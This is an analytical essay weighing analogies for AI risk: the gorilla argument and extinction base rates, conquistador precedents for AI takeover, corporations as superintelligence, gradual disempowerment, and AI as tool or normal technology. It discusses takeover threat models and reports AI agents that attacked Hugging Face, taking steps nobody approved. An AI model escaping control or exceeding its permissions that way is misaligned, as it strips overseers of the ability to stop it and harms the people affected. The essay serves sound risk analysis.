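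Some critics cite cases in which less intelligent organisms may have helped drive more intelligent ones extinct. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, gives the example of plants in the Late Devonian period, over 350 million years ago. As plants diversified, they changed the atmosphere, which may have contributed to the loss of three-quarters of all species, many of them probably more intelligent than plants. The example suggests that organisms can cause extinctions without intelligence, but it doesn't contradict step 2, which requires only that enough intelligence would bring dominance.

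Klotz argues that general intelligence has no proven value for survival. When an asteroid impact wiped out about 76% of species 66 million years ago, the survivors tended to be small animals that ate many kinds of food and could shelter underground or in water. Horseshoe crabs have lasted 450 million years with very simple nervous systems. But the second species argument is about control, which horseshoe crabs have never had, and a species could dominate the planet even if it died out within a few thousand years.

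The comparison puts humans in the animals' place, so it is useful to know whether intelligence protects a species when a more powerful one arrives. Biologists have found evidence on both sides. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* compared mammals of similar size and found that the survivors had larger brains than their extinct relatives. Klotz cites a 2016 study in which larger-brained mammals were at greater risk because they have longer pregnancies, smaller litters and later weaning. *Assessing patterns of extinction risk amongst mammal species in Nigeria* also reports that species with heavier brains face more danger from farming, building and hunting.

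Both effects could be real, since a large brain can help each animal cope but slow the population's recovery from losses. But none of these animals could work out who was killing them and organise a defence, so we can learn little from the results about how people would fare.

### Whether AI is like a species

Step 3 treats AI as a new species, but AI is built by companies instead of evolving. Carlsmith considers this the most important difference. Chimpanzees didn't deliberately steer the process that produced humans, whereas people will control much of how they build AI systems and what powers they give them. Bostrom also acknowledges this advantage in his introduction, where he writes that we "get to make the first move". Carlsmith doesn't assume that people will use it well enough.

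*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) reports that the psychologist and writer Michael Shermer thinks most predictions of AI disaster rest on a false analogy between human nature and computer nature, because humans have emotions and computers don't. The survey replies that a paperclip maximiser would need no anger or ambition to wipe out humanity, only a calculation that this was efficient. It adds that an unfamiliar kind of mind would be harder to predict, which it counts as a reason for more concern. The second point seems only half right, because someone who can't predict what an AI will do has less reason to trust it, but also less reason to expect it to behave like humans among gorillas.

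Ngo acknowledges that human success came from a "relentless drive to survive and thrive" as well as from intelligence, and he worries that he may have relied too much on treating AIs like people. He replies that nobody has found a clearly better way to think about generally intelligent systems. But we expect intelligence to matter because of what it did for humans, who also had goals. Without some reason to think that AI will have large-scale goals too, the comparison lacks half of what explains human success.

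Two arguments try to supply that reason. Bostrom claims that almost any goal gives an AI reasons to stay in operation and gather resources, even without an evolved drive to do so. Dan Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) argues that selection will act on AI systems too. Companies copy and develop the systems that do well and abandon the rest, so over time the systems that remain may be those that are good at surviving. The paper warns that AIs "will likely evolve ways around our best efforts" to control them.

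This kind of selection could produce very different results depending on who, if anyone, chooses. Customers and engineers might favour pleasant, obedient systems. But if systems spread by copying themselves where nobody is watching, the process would be more like natural selection, and liking people would give them no advantage. So far, people decide which systems to keep, but they do so under competitive pressure and can see only some of what a system does.

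Hendrycks's paper also quotes Hinton's remark that there is "not a good track record" of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. That record is short, and it contains no case of less intelligent things designing a more intelligent one, testing it in advance and deciding how much electricity it gets. Hinton's remark is a good answer to anyone who assumes that control will be easy, but it gives little idea of how often a serious attempt would fail.

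### What happens to the dominated species

Even if AI comes to dominate humans, the gorilla analogy doesn't show that humans would die out, since humans dominate gorillas and gorillas still exist. Transformer's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* criticises Yudkowsky and Soares for not convincingly explaining why humans keep monkeys around, even though getting rid of them might serve human aims better.

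One reader replied that side effects of human activity endanger more than half of primate species. A few conservationists value monkeys, but humanity as a whole has repeatedly preferred timber and farmland. On this view, monkeys have survived because clearing the remaining forest hasn't yet been worth the trouble, so their survival gives humans little reason to feel safe. The reply is convincing about monkeys. It also makes the outcome depend on how much the dominant side wants what the other side lives on, and on how many of the dominant side's members care about the other.

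Richards and colleagues write that when one species has driven another to extinction, it has done so by competing for resources, hunting, or changing the environment. They argue that none of these applies to AI at present. AI systems depend on people for energy, chips and repairs, much as we depend on plants for oxygen, so a superintelligence would presumably want to preserve humanity. They concede that this would change if machines ran the whole economy from mining to chip-making, but they expect that to take a long time and to give people many chances to intervene.

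Their argument is reassuring only as long as the dependence lasts. Horses were indispensable to transport and farming until engines replaced them. Their numbers then fell steeply in many countries because people bred fewer of them, even though many people were fond of horses and hadn't set out to get rid of them.

AI Impacts compares humans and AI to weaker and more powerful countries. Powerful countries arguably control weaker ones today without wiping them out, and most colonised countries regained their independence. But colonial subjects belonged to the same species as their rulers, with similar needs and a shared capacity for shame. They could also learn to use the empire's weapons and laws, an opportunity gorillas have not had with humans. Humans facing an AI might be in either position, depending on how much more intelligent it was.

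Russell's version of the argument avoids the dispute about extinction because it concerns whether humans can keep their "supremacy and autonomy". Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, so he thinks permanent disempowerment would probably be one even if people survived. Someone who uses that definition can get from step 4 to a catastrophe without showing that AI would kill anyone. Concluding that humans would go extinct requires a further step, whose probability one might try to estimate from the history of animals.

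### Two base rates from the same history

The obvious base rate is how often animals have died out under human dominance, but this depends heavily on which animals we count.

The highest figures come from large mammals, often called megafauna and usually defined as weighing more than 44 kg as adults (Lister, 2011, *Fifty Thousand Years of Extinction*). Sandom and colleagues, in *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change*, compared losses across the world with the history of hominins, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives. In sub-Saharan Africa, where hominins and large animals had lived together for a very long time, no area lost more than 13% of its large mammals. Where *Homo sapiens* was the first hominin to arrive, including Australia and the Americas, all but three areas lost at least 30%, and two of those exceptions probably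 reflect missing data.

Changes in climate may have caused part of the loss, but the history of hominins accounted for 64% of the variation between areas and the best climate model for only 20%. A later review, *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, describes the loss of large animals in Australasia as nearly total.

The lowest figure, less than 2%, comes from counting all mammals over the past five centuries. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which keeps the Red List of threatened species, records fewer than 100 of about 6,000 mammal species as extinct since 1500. A longer period gives a figure in between, roughly 5%. According to *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity*, 351 mammal species have died out since the start of the Late Pleistocene, about 130,000 years ago. Together with the species still alive, they total about 6,350.

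| Reference class | Share that died out |
|---|---|
| Large mammals where *Homo sapiens* was the first hominin to arrive | At least 30% in almost every area |
| Large mammals in sub-Saharan Africa | At most 13% |
| All mammal species over about 130,000 years | Roughly 5% |
| All mammal species since 1500 | Less than 2% |

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance (an invented figure) that AI will one day stand to humans as humans stand to other animals. Multiplying by 30% gives a 15% chance of extinction, and multiplying by 2% gives 1%, although the person has learned nothing new about AI. The difference matters because some forecasters start from the second species comparison when they estimate the risk.

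Neither class is the right one by default. The class of large mammals is a suspicious choice because people notice it through its losses. Lister points out that the extinctions of this period, unlike the great mass extinctions, affected only large mammals, so choosing that class guarantees a high figure.

On the other hand, the figure since 1500 leaves out every species that humans had already wiped out, so it covers only those that were tough, small or remote enough to survive until then. It also covers a short period and doesn't show how much extinction rates have risen. Losses on the scale of those 351 species would take about 810 years at current rates, compared with 1.75 million years at the rates of the early Late Pleistocene.

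Large mammals were vulnerable largely because they bred slowly and people hunted them. Adult humans are heavy enough to count as megafauna, but their weight alone doesn't show that AI would endanger them, since nobody expects an AI to hunt for meat. Humans also live on every continent, and a wide range usually protects a species. The Nigerian study found that mammals with small ranges were at greater risk from several threats, and Klotz notes that a wide geographic range was the most consistent predictor of which groups survived mass extinctions. A wide range would help a lot against a side effect such as the loss of one habitat, but much less against an opponent that was deliberately looking for people.

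The contrast between Africa and Australia is more suggestive. If African animals did better because they had time to adapt as hominins became more dangerous, gradual improvement in AI might be safer for people than sudden improvement. People could examine this hypothesis by other means, but 13% and 30% are not estimates of the risks from slow and fast AI progress.

A deeper problem with all four figures is that the same species, humans, was responsible every time, so the hundreds or thousands of animals don't count as separate cases. Richards and colleagues know of no other example of a more intelligent species wiping out a less intelligent one. However carefully we count the victims, there has been only one trial of what happens when a far more intelligent species appears, and its result was mixed.

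Changing what we count as a bad outcome has as large an effect as changing the class. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* uses genetic data from 139 surviving species of large animals to reconstruct their past numbers. It finds declines in 91% of the species and estimates that the total number and weight of large animals fell by 92–95% over the past 50,000 years. All of these species count as survivors in the table, so the 2% figure offers little reassurance that AI would leave humanity in a condition worth having.

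Ngo separates how likely the argument is to be right from how seriously to take it. He borrows an example from Russell, in which a message from space announces that aliens will land within the next century. People might doubt the message and have no idea whether the aliens were hostile, but they should still prepare. Ngo warns that this reasoning shouldn't be used to defend AI safety as a major priority if the chance of catastrophe is much less than 1%. His defence therefore still needs a rough probability, which the comparison with animals doesn't provide.

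### Conquerors no more intelligent than the conquered

Daniel Kokotajlo uses an analogy in which both sides are human. In AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, he describes three small groups of Europeans who defeated much larger powers in the early 16th century.

- **Hernán Cortés** landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, and Cortés had taken its capital by 1521.
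- **Francisco Pizarro** entered the still larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He captured the emperor in an ambush, ruled through him for a time, then killed him.
- **Afonso de Albuquerque** helped to plan Portugal's seizure of the main ports around the Indian Ocean, and had largely achieved it by 1513. He usually had about a thousand soldiers, and some of his enemies had more cannons than he did.

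Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world quickly, even if it has few resources, knows little about the region and is divided by infighting. He thinks the conquerors' technology was better but not overwhelmingly so, and that they were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had done similar things before. An AI might therefore manage a takeover without miraculous weapons. The conclusion is about what is possible, and he says it proves nothing about AI.

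Matthew Barnett, who also collected misleading analogies, objected that Kokotajlo had hardly mentioned disease. Before Pizarro arrived, smallpox killed the Inca emperor, his heir and much of his court, which led to a civil war. Between 60% and 90% of the population died within a few years. Africans had immunity to the diseases that devastated the Americas, and Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa until the late 19th century, although many African states had no better technology than the Aztecs or Incas. Barnett thought any lesson for AI concerned engineered pandemics.

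Kokotajlo answered that disease played no part in Afonso's success. He also argued that a 90% fall in population would still have left the Spaniards vastly outnumbered. Odds of 10,000 to one would have become 1,000 to one, and a victory against those odds would still need explaining. Barnett replied that losing nine people in ten also destroys a society's chain of command and may leave no functioning state to conquer.

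The order of events supports Kokotajlo's argument in one case, because Cortés had captured the Aztec emperor and allied himself with the city of Tlaxcala before smallpox struck. Kokotajlo also thought the death toll at the time of the conquests was closer to 50%, comparable to the Black Death in Europe, which didn't lead to small bands of adventurers taking over kingdoms. He briefly accepted a caveat limiting his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew it after reading three long histories. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said his overall opinion hadn't changed.

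A different doubt about the precedent concerns the conquerors' allies. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, so at most roughly 1% of his side was Spanish. The conquest could equally well be described as a rebellion against the Aztecs that a few foreigners joined and later betrayed. Kokotajlo thinks this reliance on allies makes the precedent more relevant to AI. He suggests imagining a war between two groups of humans, one with AI advisers who gradually become the real rulers of the winning side. This is more plausible than robots fighting everyone at once. It also means that an AI without an army would need people willing to fight on its side, and they could refuse.

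The selection of cases is harder to defend. Kokotajlo denies cherry-picking them, arguing that three such conquests from one small region within a few decades can hardly be a coincidence. He had never heard of Afonso before he began writing, and found him after predicting that there would be a third example. This was a real but fairly easy test, since he was looking for a success and not counting failures. He says the conquistadors had few failed attempts, but there were some famous ones. Pánfilo de Narváez, who commanded the Spanish force sent to arrest Cortés, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and four of them survived. Estimating a base rate would require a list of every small expedition of the period, including those that turned back or disappeared.

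Barnett made a useful distinction. He agreed that small groups with slight advantages can sometimes take over large areas, but not that slight advantages are often enough by themselves. The three conquests support the first claim whatever the role of smallpox. They also somewhat complicate the gorilla problem, because the Spaniards weren't more intelligent than the Aztecs. If experience, alliances and luck can decide who rules an empire, then intelligence is only one of the things that would decide a conflict with AI, and a less intelligent system with many human supporters might be more dangerous than a brilliant one with none.

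## Corporations as a comparison for superintelligent AI

Gorillas had no practice in dealing with a more capable species, but people already live with organisations that can do far more than any individual. Boeing can design a much better airliner than any one of its engineers could. Several writers have therefore compared superintelligent AI with corporations, and they have reached at least three different conclusions:

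- Powerful agents with goals that none of their members hold already exist, so misaligned AI would be a new version of something familiar.
- People who fear AI are really afraid of capitalism.
- People keep control of organisations more capable than themselves, so they could keep control of AI too.

The same facts about companies serve as a warning in one of these arguments and as reassurance in another, so each argument needs a further premise about which features of companies AI would share.

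### Goals that no member holds

Ajeya Cotra has said that companies are made up of people but often pursue something other than a simple average of what those people want. *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander on Slate Star Codex, gives the example of Facebook. Its employees know that people enjoy meaningful friendships offline, but the company has no incentive to act on this. The example shows that an organisation can understand what people value without being motivated by it.

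The comparison is older than the current debate. Kuipers (2012) described corporations as artificial creatures that already take part in society as intelligent agents. He thought the danger from robots was very small, and wanted people to work out the rights and responsibilities of corporations instead.

The science fiction writer Charles Stross gave the comparison its best-known name, "slow AI". *Dude, you broke the future!* (Stross, 2018), the text of a December 2017 talk, calls corporations "very old, very slow AIs". Whether companies sell cars, beer or insurance, they all pursue revenue, because one that makes no money goes bankrupt or gets bought. Stross recognises this as Bostrom's instrumental convergence, since a company needs money whatever its other goals are. He adds that carmakers, oil companies, road builders and insurers together form a system that kills about 1.25 million people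 a year in accidents, as a side effect of selling cars.

Stross also describes how people restrain this system. In the 1930s, indicators and four-wheel brakes were optional on cars, which regulation has since made much safer. But regulators often come from the industry they regulate, and the law can be slow. The European Union's rule on cookie notices took effect in 2011, when websites already had other ways to track their visitors.

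Companies are better evidence for Bostrom's claim than a story about paperclips, because millions of them exist. However, founders usually set companies up to make money, so revenue is often the goal itself rather than a means to another. Companies that neglect revenue also disappear, so the survivors would be good at making money even if most companies had started out indifferent to it. Hendrycks expects similar selection among AI systems, but selection is different from a single intelligent agent working out that it needs resources.

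Companies also tend not to last long. According to Stross, the typical lifespan of a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, has fallen from 60 years in the 1950s to less than 20 now. Some companies disappear because their directors accept a good offer for them, whereas a paperclip maximiser would accept one only if it expected the sale to produce more paperclips.

### Whether fear of AI is fear of capitalism

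The science fiction writer Ted Chiang drew a different conclusion in the same month as Stross's talk. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) discusses Elon Musk's example of a strawberry-picking AI that destroys civilisation to make room for strawberry fields. Chiang thinks this AI does what every technology start-up would like to do, growing exponentially and destroying its competitors until it has a monopoly. In his view, technologists imagine AI this way because they are used to companies that behave like this and can't conceive of moderation as a virtue. He accepts that their fears are probably genuine but doesn't think they reflect a real threat. In a later interview, quoted in University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, he said that most fears about technology are best understood as fears about how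 capitalism will use it.

Alexander replied to Chiang in a 2018 post. He agreed that companies and superintelligent AIs would be alike in pursuing a target and ignoring much of what people value, but he didn't see how this could show that AI was harmless. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, and nobody concludes from this that fusion power will never exist.

He also distrusted the claim that technologists were projecting their own faults onto machines, because anyone who looks for such resemblances will find them. He parodied this reasoning by applying it to black holes, saying that star physicists like Einstein help science departments suck up all of a university's money, so they imagined stars that suck up everything nearby. He added that the theory didn't come from Silicon Valley. Bostrom was a professor at Oxford, and technology billionaires took an interest only later.

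Even if Chiang is right about the billionaires' motives, this should barely affect an estimate of the risk. If Musk would fear a ruthless AI whether or not anyone was going to build one, his fear has a likelihood ratio close to 1. That is a good reason to give his fear almost no weight, but it doesn't change the strength of the arguments about goals and resources.

In his one argument about AI itself, Chiang finds it odd that an AI could solve problems no human can solve but never step back and ask whether its plan was a good idea. His own description of companies weakens this argument. He writes that the people who run companies are presumably capable of stepping back, but that capitalism doesn't reward them for it. A system can therefore carry out a bad plan even if it is able to recognise that the plan is bad.

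He also considers superintelligence so poorly defined that it could just as well be a kindly genie or a mathematician absorbed in proofs. A reader of Slate Star Codex replied that if a superintelligence could equally well take any of a billion forms, it would be strange to assume most of them are safe. Neither has a reason to treat the forms as equally likely, since developers will choose some far more often than others.

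Other readers thought Alexander had missed that Chiang was writing about capitalism and using AI to illustrate it. One of them connected the two dangers by arguing that companies that care mainly about money are the most likely to build a dangerous AI. This seems the most useful version of Chiang's idea, because a company's incentives directly affect what it trains its systems to do and how long it spends testing them, whereas a resemblance between companies and AI might be a coincidence.

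### What a company can't do

AI Impacts lists the reassuring use of the comparison as a counterargument to two of its ten arguments for AI risk. One is that highly competent agents with the wrong goals would end up controlling the future. Corporations seem to fit this description too, so anyone who accepts the argument has to explain why corporations are not an existential risk. The other is that AI will make better decisions than people, who will therefore hand most decisions to AI systems and lose control. The counterargument is that companies are also more competent than individuals, but people avoid being overpowered by keeping track of which companies are trustworthy and making them compete for customers. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* is more positive, describing corporations as sociopaths that have done great damage but have also been a great force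 for good.

Companies have sometimes overpowered people. The East India Company, for example, ruled large parts of India with its own army until the British government took over in 1858. But no company has come close to ruling the world, and this needs explaining. *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on Arbital, a reference site on AI alignment that Yudkowsky co-founded, offers an explanation by listing things that a superintelligent AI could do and a company can't.

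One difference is speed. A company can assign a thousand people to a job, but it can't make each of them think faster, and some parts of a job have to wait for others. If a fifth of the work must happen one step at a time, and the company can divide the rest evenly among 1,000 employees, they will finish only about five times as fast as one person:

$$\frac{1}{0.2 + 0.8/1000} \approx 4.98$$

An AI that thought 100 times faster than a person (an invented figure) could also speed up work that can't be divided among people. With a two-month lead over its nearest rival, it could do almost 17 years' worth of human thinking before the rival caught up, although it would still have to wait for experiments and factories. Governments can deal with companies partly because both think at the same speed, so this difference weakens the reassuring conclusion and supports Stross's warning. He expects the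 law to do even worse against fast-changing AI than it has against companies.

Companies also can't do much better than their best member on tasks that are hard to divide. A company the size of Microsoft trying to win a game of Go in 2010 could have chosen its strongest player, but it probably would not have played far above that person's level. Kasparov once won a chess game against a large team of people from around the world.

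A simple calculation shows why adding people helps so little. Suppose each person proposes one plan, plan quality is normally distributed with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and the company always recognises the best plan.

| People who propose a plan | Average quality of the best plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 115 |
| 100 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 132 |
| 1,000,000 | 149 |

A single strategist whose plans averaged 150 would do slightly better than a million ordinary people. A company can't hire anyone better than the best strategist alive. Real companies do worse than the table suggests, because colleagues often have similar ideas and managers don't always recognise the best one. According to Arbital, companies are usually worse at strategy than their smartest employee.

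This limit also weakens the reassuring conclusion. People can usually work out what a company is planning, because other people made the plan, but they might not understand the plans of a superintelligent AI. The limit has little effect on the warning about goals, because a company can do harm, such as polluting a river, without exceptional planning.

Companies are far better than individuals at designing an airliner because engineers can divide the work. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* explains that Bostrom distinguished three kinds of superintelligence, based on speed, quality of thought, and the combined work of many minds. Corporations come closest to the third kind, collective superintelligence, but Bostrom reserved that term for systems much more powerful than any existing human group.

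An AI also differs from a company in how it could grow. A company has to hire people, who need training and have to explain things to one another. An AI could copy itself whenever it obtained more computers, and Arbital supposes that the copies would cooperate perfectly. The copies would be a great advantage on work that can be split up, but they might add less to strategy, because a million copies of one system would probably have more similar ideas than a million people would. However, developers or the AI itself could replace every copy with a better version, whereas a company can't redesign its executives' brains. Copying mainly weakens the hope that competition will restrain AI, since one system could grow to the size of an industry without hiring anyone.

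The last difference is that companies depend on human workers, which matters whether the comparison is used to warn or to reassure. Tobacco companies have sometimes treated outsiders with psychopathic disregard, but their staff would probably refuse to help turn everyone, themselves included, into paperclips. What workers will accept therefore limits what a company can do. An AI might have no such limit, so experience with companies may lead people to underestimate how badly a misaligned AI would behave.

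These differences make it harder to treat AI as just capitalism under another name, though they don't show that Chiang is wrong about technologists' motives.

### Replacing the staff with AI

In 2017, people who compared AI with a company were usually imagining a single machine. Developers now run large groups of AI agents at once, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had organised themselves rather like a company without human staff. This raises the question of which checks on companies would still be effective if AI did the work.

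Employees can refuse to take part in a crime, or report it. Suppose 50 employees know about a fraud and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64%. If the company replaced them with 50 copies of one AI that all made the same choice, the chance would be 2%. Real copies receive different information and don't always act alike, so the true figure would probably be in between.

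The similarity of the copies could also help. If a developer managed to train the system to report fraud reliably, all 50 copies would do so, giving the company more reliable witnesses than most employers have. Whether this check works would then depend on the training.

The law restrains companies largely by threatening the people inside them. Arbital points out that if a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, the people who had taken the greatest legal risks wouldn't get all of the benefit. Courts can't send an AI worker to prison, but they can punish the managers who use it, which gives those managers a reason to supervise it. However, a few managers can't read everything that thousands of agents write to one another. They would probably need other AI systems to read it, and would have to trust those too.

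Every company is also held in check by rivals, trading partners and governments whose staff are as clever and fast as its own. Superintelligent AI could face a similar check if several developers had systems of similar ability, as the idea of AI systems competing for users assumes. The check would fail if one system got far ahead or if supposed competitors helped one another. Competition can also do harm, because a company that insists on slow human approval may lose business to one that doesn't.

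Finally, shareholders can dismiss a company's directors, and they would keep this right if AI replaced the staff. But they depend on managers and auditors to tell them what is happening, and in a fully automated company that information would come from AI. Shareholders also have little reason to stop misconduct that makes them money, so this check has always protected investors better than the public.

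### Losing influence without a takeover

These checks could weaken even if no AI disobeyed anyone. Scott Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* (Slate Star Codex, 2016) considers automating whole corporations as well as their workers. It compares the result to a strategy game in which players mine resources to build weapons, use the weapons to conquer territory, then mine that territory for more resources, and so on forever.

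*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) makes the broader argument that people could lose their influence over society's main systems little by little, until the loss amounted to an existential catastrophe. This would not require a hostile AI or any one transformative advance in AI capabilities, because existing trends and incentives could cause it.

Companies show how people might lose influence as AI replaces workers. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have to consider what people want to some extent. Suppose a company replaces its staff with AI one department at a time. Each replacement saves money and seems harmless, but eventually no employees are left to strike or leak documents. If most companies did the same, the government would collect most of its taxes from automated businesses, and politicians would have less reason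 to listen to people without jobs.

If this is right, it undermines the reassuring conclusion. People may have avoided being overpowered by companies mainly because companies were made of people, rather than because people are good at controlling organisations more capable than themselves. Past success with companies would then be very little evidence that people could control automated ones.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they assume AI progress will continue uninterrupted while people are gradually disempowered. This assumption is questionable, because people losing their jobs could vote for restrictions, strike or sue companies. They would have the most power to do so early on, while companies still needed them. But each step would harm only some people, while others would benefit from cheaper goods, so opposition might be hard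 to organise in time.

Kulveit and colleagues think people can prevent the outcome, though only with a lot of research, international coordination and regulation. Their argument describes another route to catastrophe, which gives some reason to raise an estimate that had counted only sudden takeovers, but it doesn't establish how much to raise it.

### Large models as markets and bureaucracies

The arguments so far mostly treat a company as an agent with goals. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans describe large AI models, such as those behind chatbots, as a new way for people to use information that others have gathered, comparable to print, markets and bureaucracies. They think it is wrong to understand these models as agents with goals.

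A market price summarises a lot of information about who wants a product and what it costs to make, so buyers can act on the price without knowing the details. Similarly, a large model summarises an enormous amount of human writing and lets people rearrange it. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is in effect drawing on thousands of earlier applicants, as well as the workers who rated the model's answers during training.

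On this view, people imagine agents because stories about characters are easier to think about than large social systems. We talk about what "the market" wants, and the law treats companies as persons. Stross cites the legal status of companies to support his claim that they are artificial beings, whereas Farrell and colleagues cite it as an example of people mistaking something for an agent.

Farrell and colleagues still think AI could do harm. Before the 2008 financial crisis, central banks had reduced the economy to a few important variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where instability was building. Large AI models also leave things out, and they tend to be least accurate in situations that were rare in their training data. If many institutions relied on similar models, they might all overlook the same unusual problem. Farrell and colleagues also worry that a few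 owners could take most of the benefits, which is close to Chiang's concern about the power of technology companies.

People eventually built institutions, such as libel law for print and deposit insurance for banks, to limit the harm done by earlier social technologies. Farrell and colleagues emphasise that these institutions took sustained effort and needed constant revision. Their view therefore counts against a takeover by an AI with its own aims, but not against gradual disempowerment, which could happen even if AI systems had no aims.

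The main weakness of their view is its account of agents. They accept that somebody might one day build an artificial agent, but in 2025 they thought existing systems fell very far short of humans' ability to explore the world and form new goals. They also denied that more data and computing power would turn large models into agents. Farrell and Shalizi's follow-up, *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), still calls it a category error to think of large models as "self-motivated agents in the making".

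That description doesn't fit the agents that broke into Hugging Face very well. They got their original task from people, so they weren't entirely self-motivated. But the same is true of most employees, and an agent pursuing an assigned task can still do things that nobody wanted. A large model may be a summary of human writing when someone consults it for a cover letter, and part of an agent when a developer gives it tools and a task and leaves it running for days. Anyone estimating the chance of a takeover needs to consider the second case, including what the system has access to and who can stop it.

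## Comparisons that make AI seem safe: tools, electricity and upbringing

People who expect AI to turn out well also reason from comparisons. Someone who thinks of AI as map software, or as this century's electricity, starts from a long record of inventions that people learned to manage. These comparisons are less dramatic than stories about genies and gorillas, so listeners may not notice that they are analogies. Listeners still need a reason to think that whatever kept the familiar thing safe will also keep AI safe.

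### AI as a tool

In a 2023 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, host Rob Wiblin guessed that people who don't worry about AI picture it as something like a toaster. His guest, Ajeya Cotra, suggested Google Maps as a fairer example. On this view, AI's makers are designing it to do what they want, as the makers of Google Maps did. Wiblin imagined such people adding that tools have never got out of control before.

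Tools have sometimes had effects their makers did not intend. In 1988 a graduate student released a program he had written himself, meaning it to spread quietly across the early internet. He misjudged how often it should copy itself, and it disabled thousands of computers within about a day.

Cotra answered that programmers decided what Google Maps should do and wrote code that does it, whereas AI developers use a search procedure whose workings they can't follow, and which favours systems that are creative and understand their situation. She thought breeding or raising an animal was a closer comparison. The difference from Google Maps is real, because an engineer can trace a wrong turning to a line of code or an error in the map, but nobody can yet trace most of a language model's behaviour to particular parameters.

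However, Google Maps has used a neural network to predict arrival times since about 2020, and nobody wrote that network's behaviour line by line either. The network is harmless because it only produces an estimate on a screen, which the driver can ignore. Bakers also relied on yeast for thousands of years before anyone knew it was alive. Cotra's reply removes one reason for confidence in AI, but it doesn't show that a system is dangerous just because nobody designed it in detail.

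In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, for neglecting the difference between a "tool AI" and an agent. A tool AI, in his sense, works out which action would be best and displays the answer, and a person decides whether to act on it. One of his examples was Google Maps, which shows a route that the driver can follow or ignore. He thought very powerful AI might take this form too, so people could use its intelligence without letting it act for them.

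Developers have since built agents as well, largely because customers will pay more for finished work than for advice. An assistant that waits for approval at every step is slow, so a company can save money by removing the approvals. Agents in 2026 can work for hours or days, running code and using whatever accounts they can reach. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took many steps that nobody had proposed or approved.

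The tool comparison fits a chatbot that suggests a recipe, but it fits the same model much less well when someone gives it a password and a task and leaves it to work unsupervised. People still start these agents, pay for their computers and set their permissions, so they have more control over them than over a wild animal. But the tool comparison depends on people maintaining that control, and calling a system a tool doesn't show that they are maintaining it.

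Wiblin put a harder case to Cotra, the economy. People built it and don't fully understand it, yet few expect it to become a threat to humanity next year. As he then pointed out, people in 1500 understood the economy very badly, but it had changed so gradually for so long that they could reasonably expect another year like the last. AI is changing too quickly to justify that confidence. A better comparison would be something that greatly changed people's lives and still remained under their control.

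### AI as electricity

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have developed this comparison furthest. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) describes AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, and they expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

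"AI as Normal Technology" presents the statement that AI is normal technology as a description of current AI, a prediction, and a recommendation about how to treat it. The recommendation can't support the prediction, because governments might be wise to treat AI like electricity even if it turns out to behave differently.

The prediction of slow change depends on how inventions spread. Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, from a talk at a World Bank conference, divide this spread into four stages and list something that slows each one.

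| Stage | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| New methods | Language models | Researchers all pursue the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Systems can do a task but not reliably |
| Early use | People making simple apps | Users need time to learn, and some uses need safety checks |
| Adaptation | Software made for each person | Organisations, laws and habits have to change |

Factory electrification is the main historical case. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Early attempts to electrify such factories brought little advantage, as Tim O'Reilly recounts after a conversation with Narayanan. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the work. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but American factories didn't see most of the benefit until the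 1920s.

The economic historian Paul David (1989) had used this case to explain why computers weren't yet making the economy much more productive. He wrote that people in 1900 could have seen electric dynamos "everywhere but in the economic statistics". He also warned that the analogy would have many limitations if readers took it very literally.

The comparison with electricity passes Bartha's test fairly well as an argument about the economy. Electrification was slow because owners had to reorganise their factories, and companies that adopt AI have to reorganise too. Narayanan's figures showed the same gap between having a technology and benefiting from it. About 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but only for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. He estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that people were 25% more productive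 in the hours when they used it.

Narayanan also uses radiology as an example. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would clearly do better within five years, but Narayanan points to projections that radiology will grow for decades. He adds that this doesn't seem to be because anyone has identified a skill at which radiologists beat AI, so a job may be more than a collection of tasks. Radiology is a favourable example for his argument, though, because people remember it for outlasting a famous warning. His slides also acknowledge that the internet "decimated" some professions.

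### Slow adoption and human control

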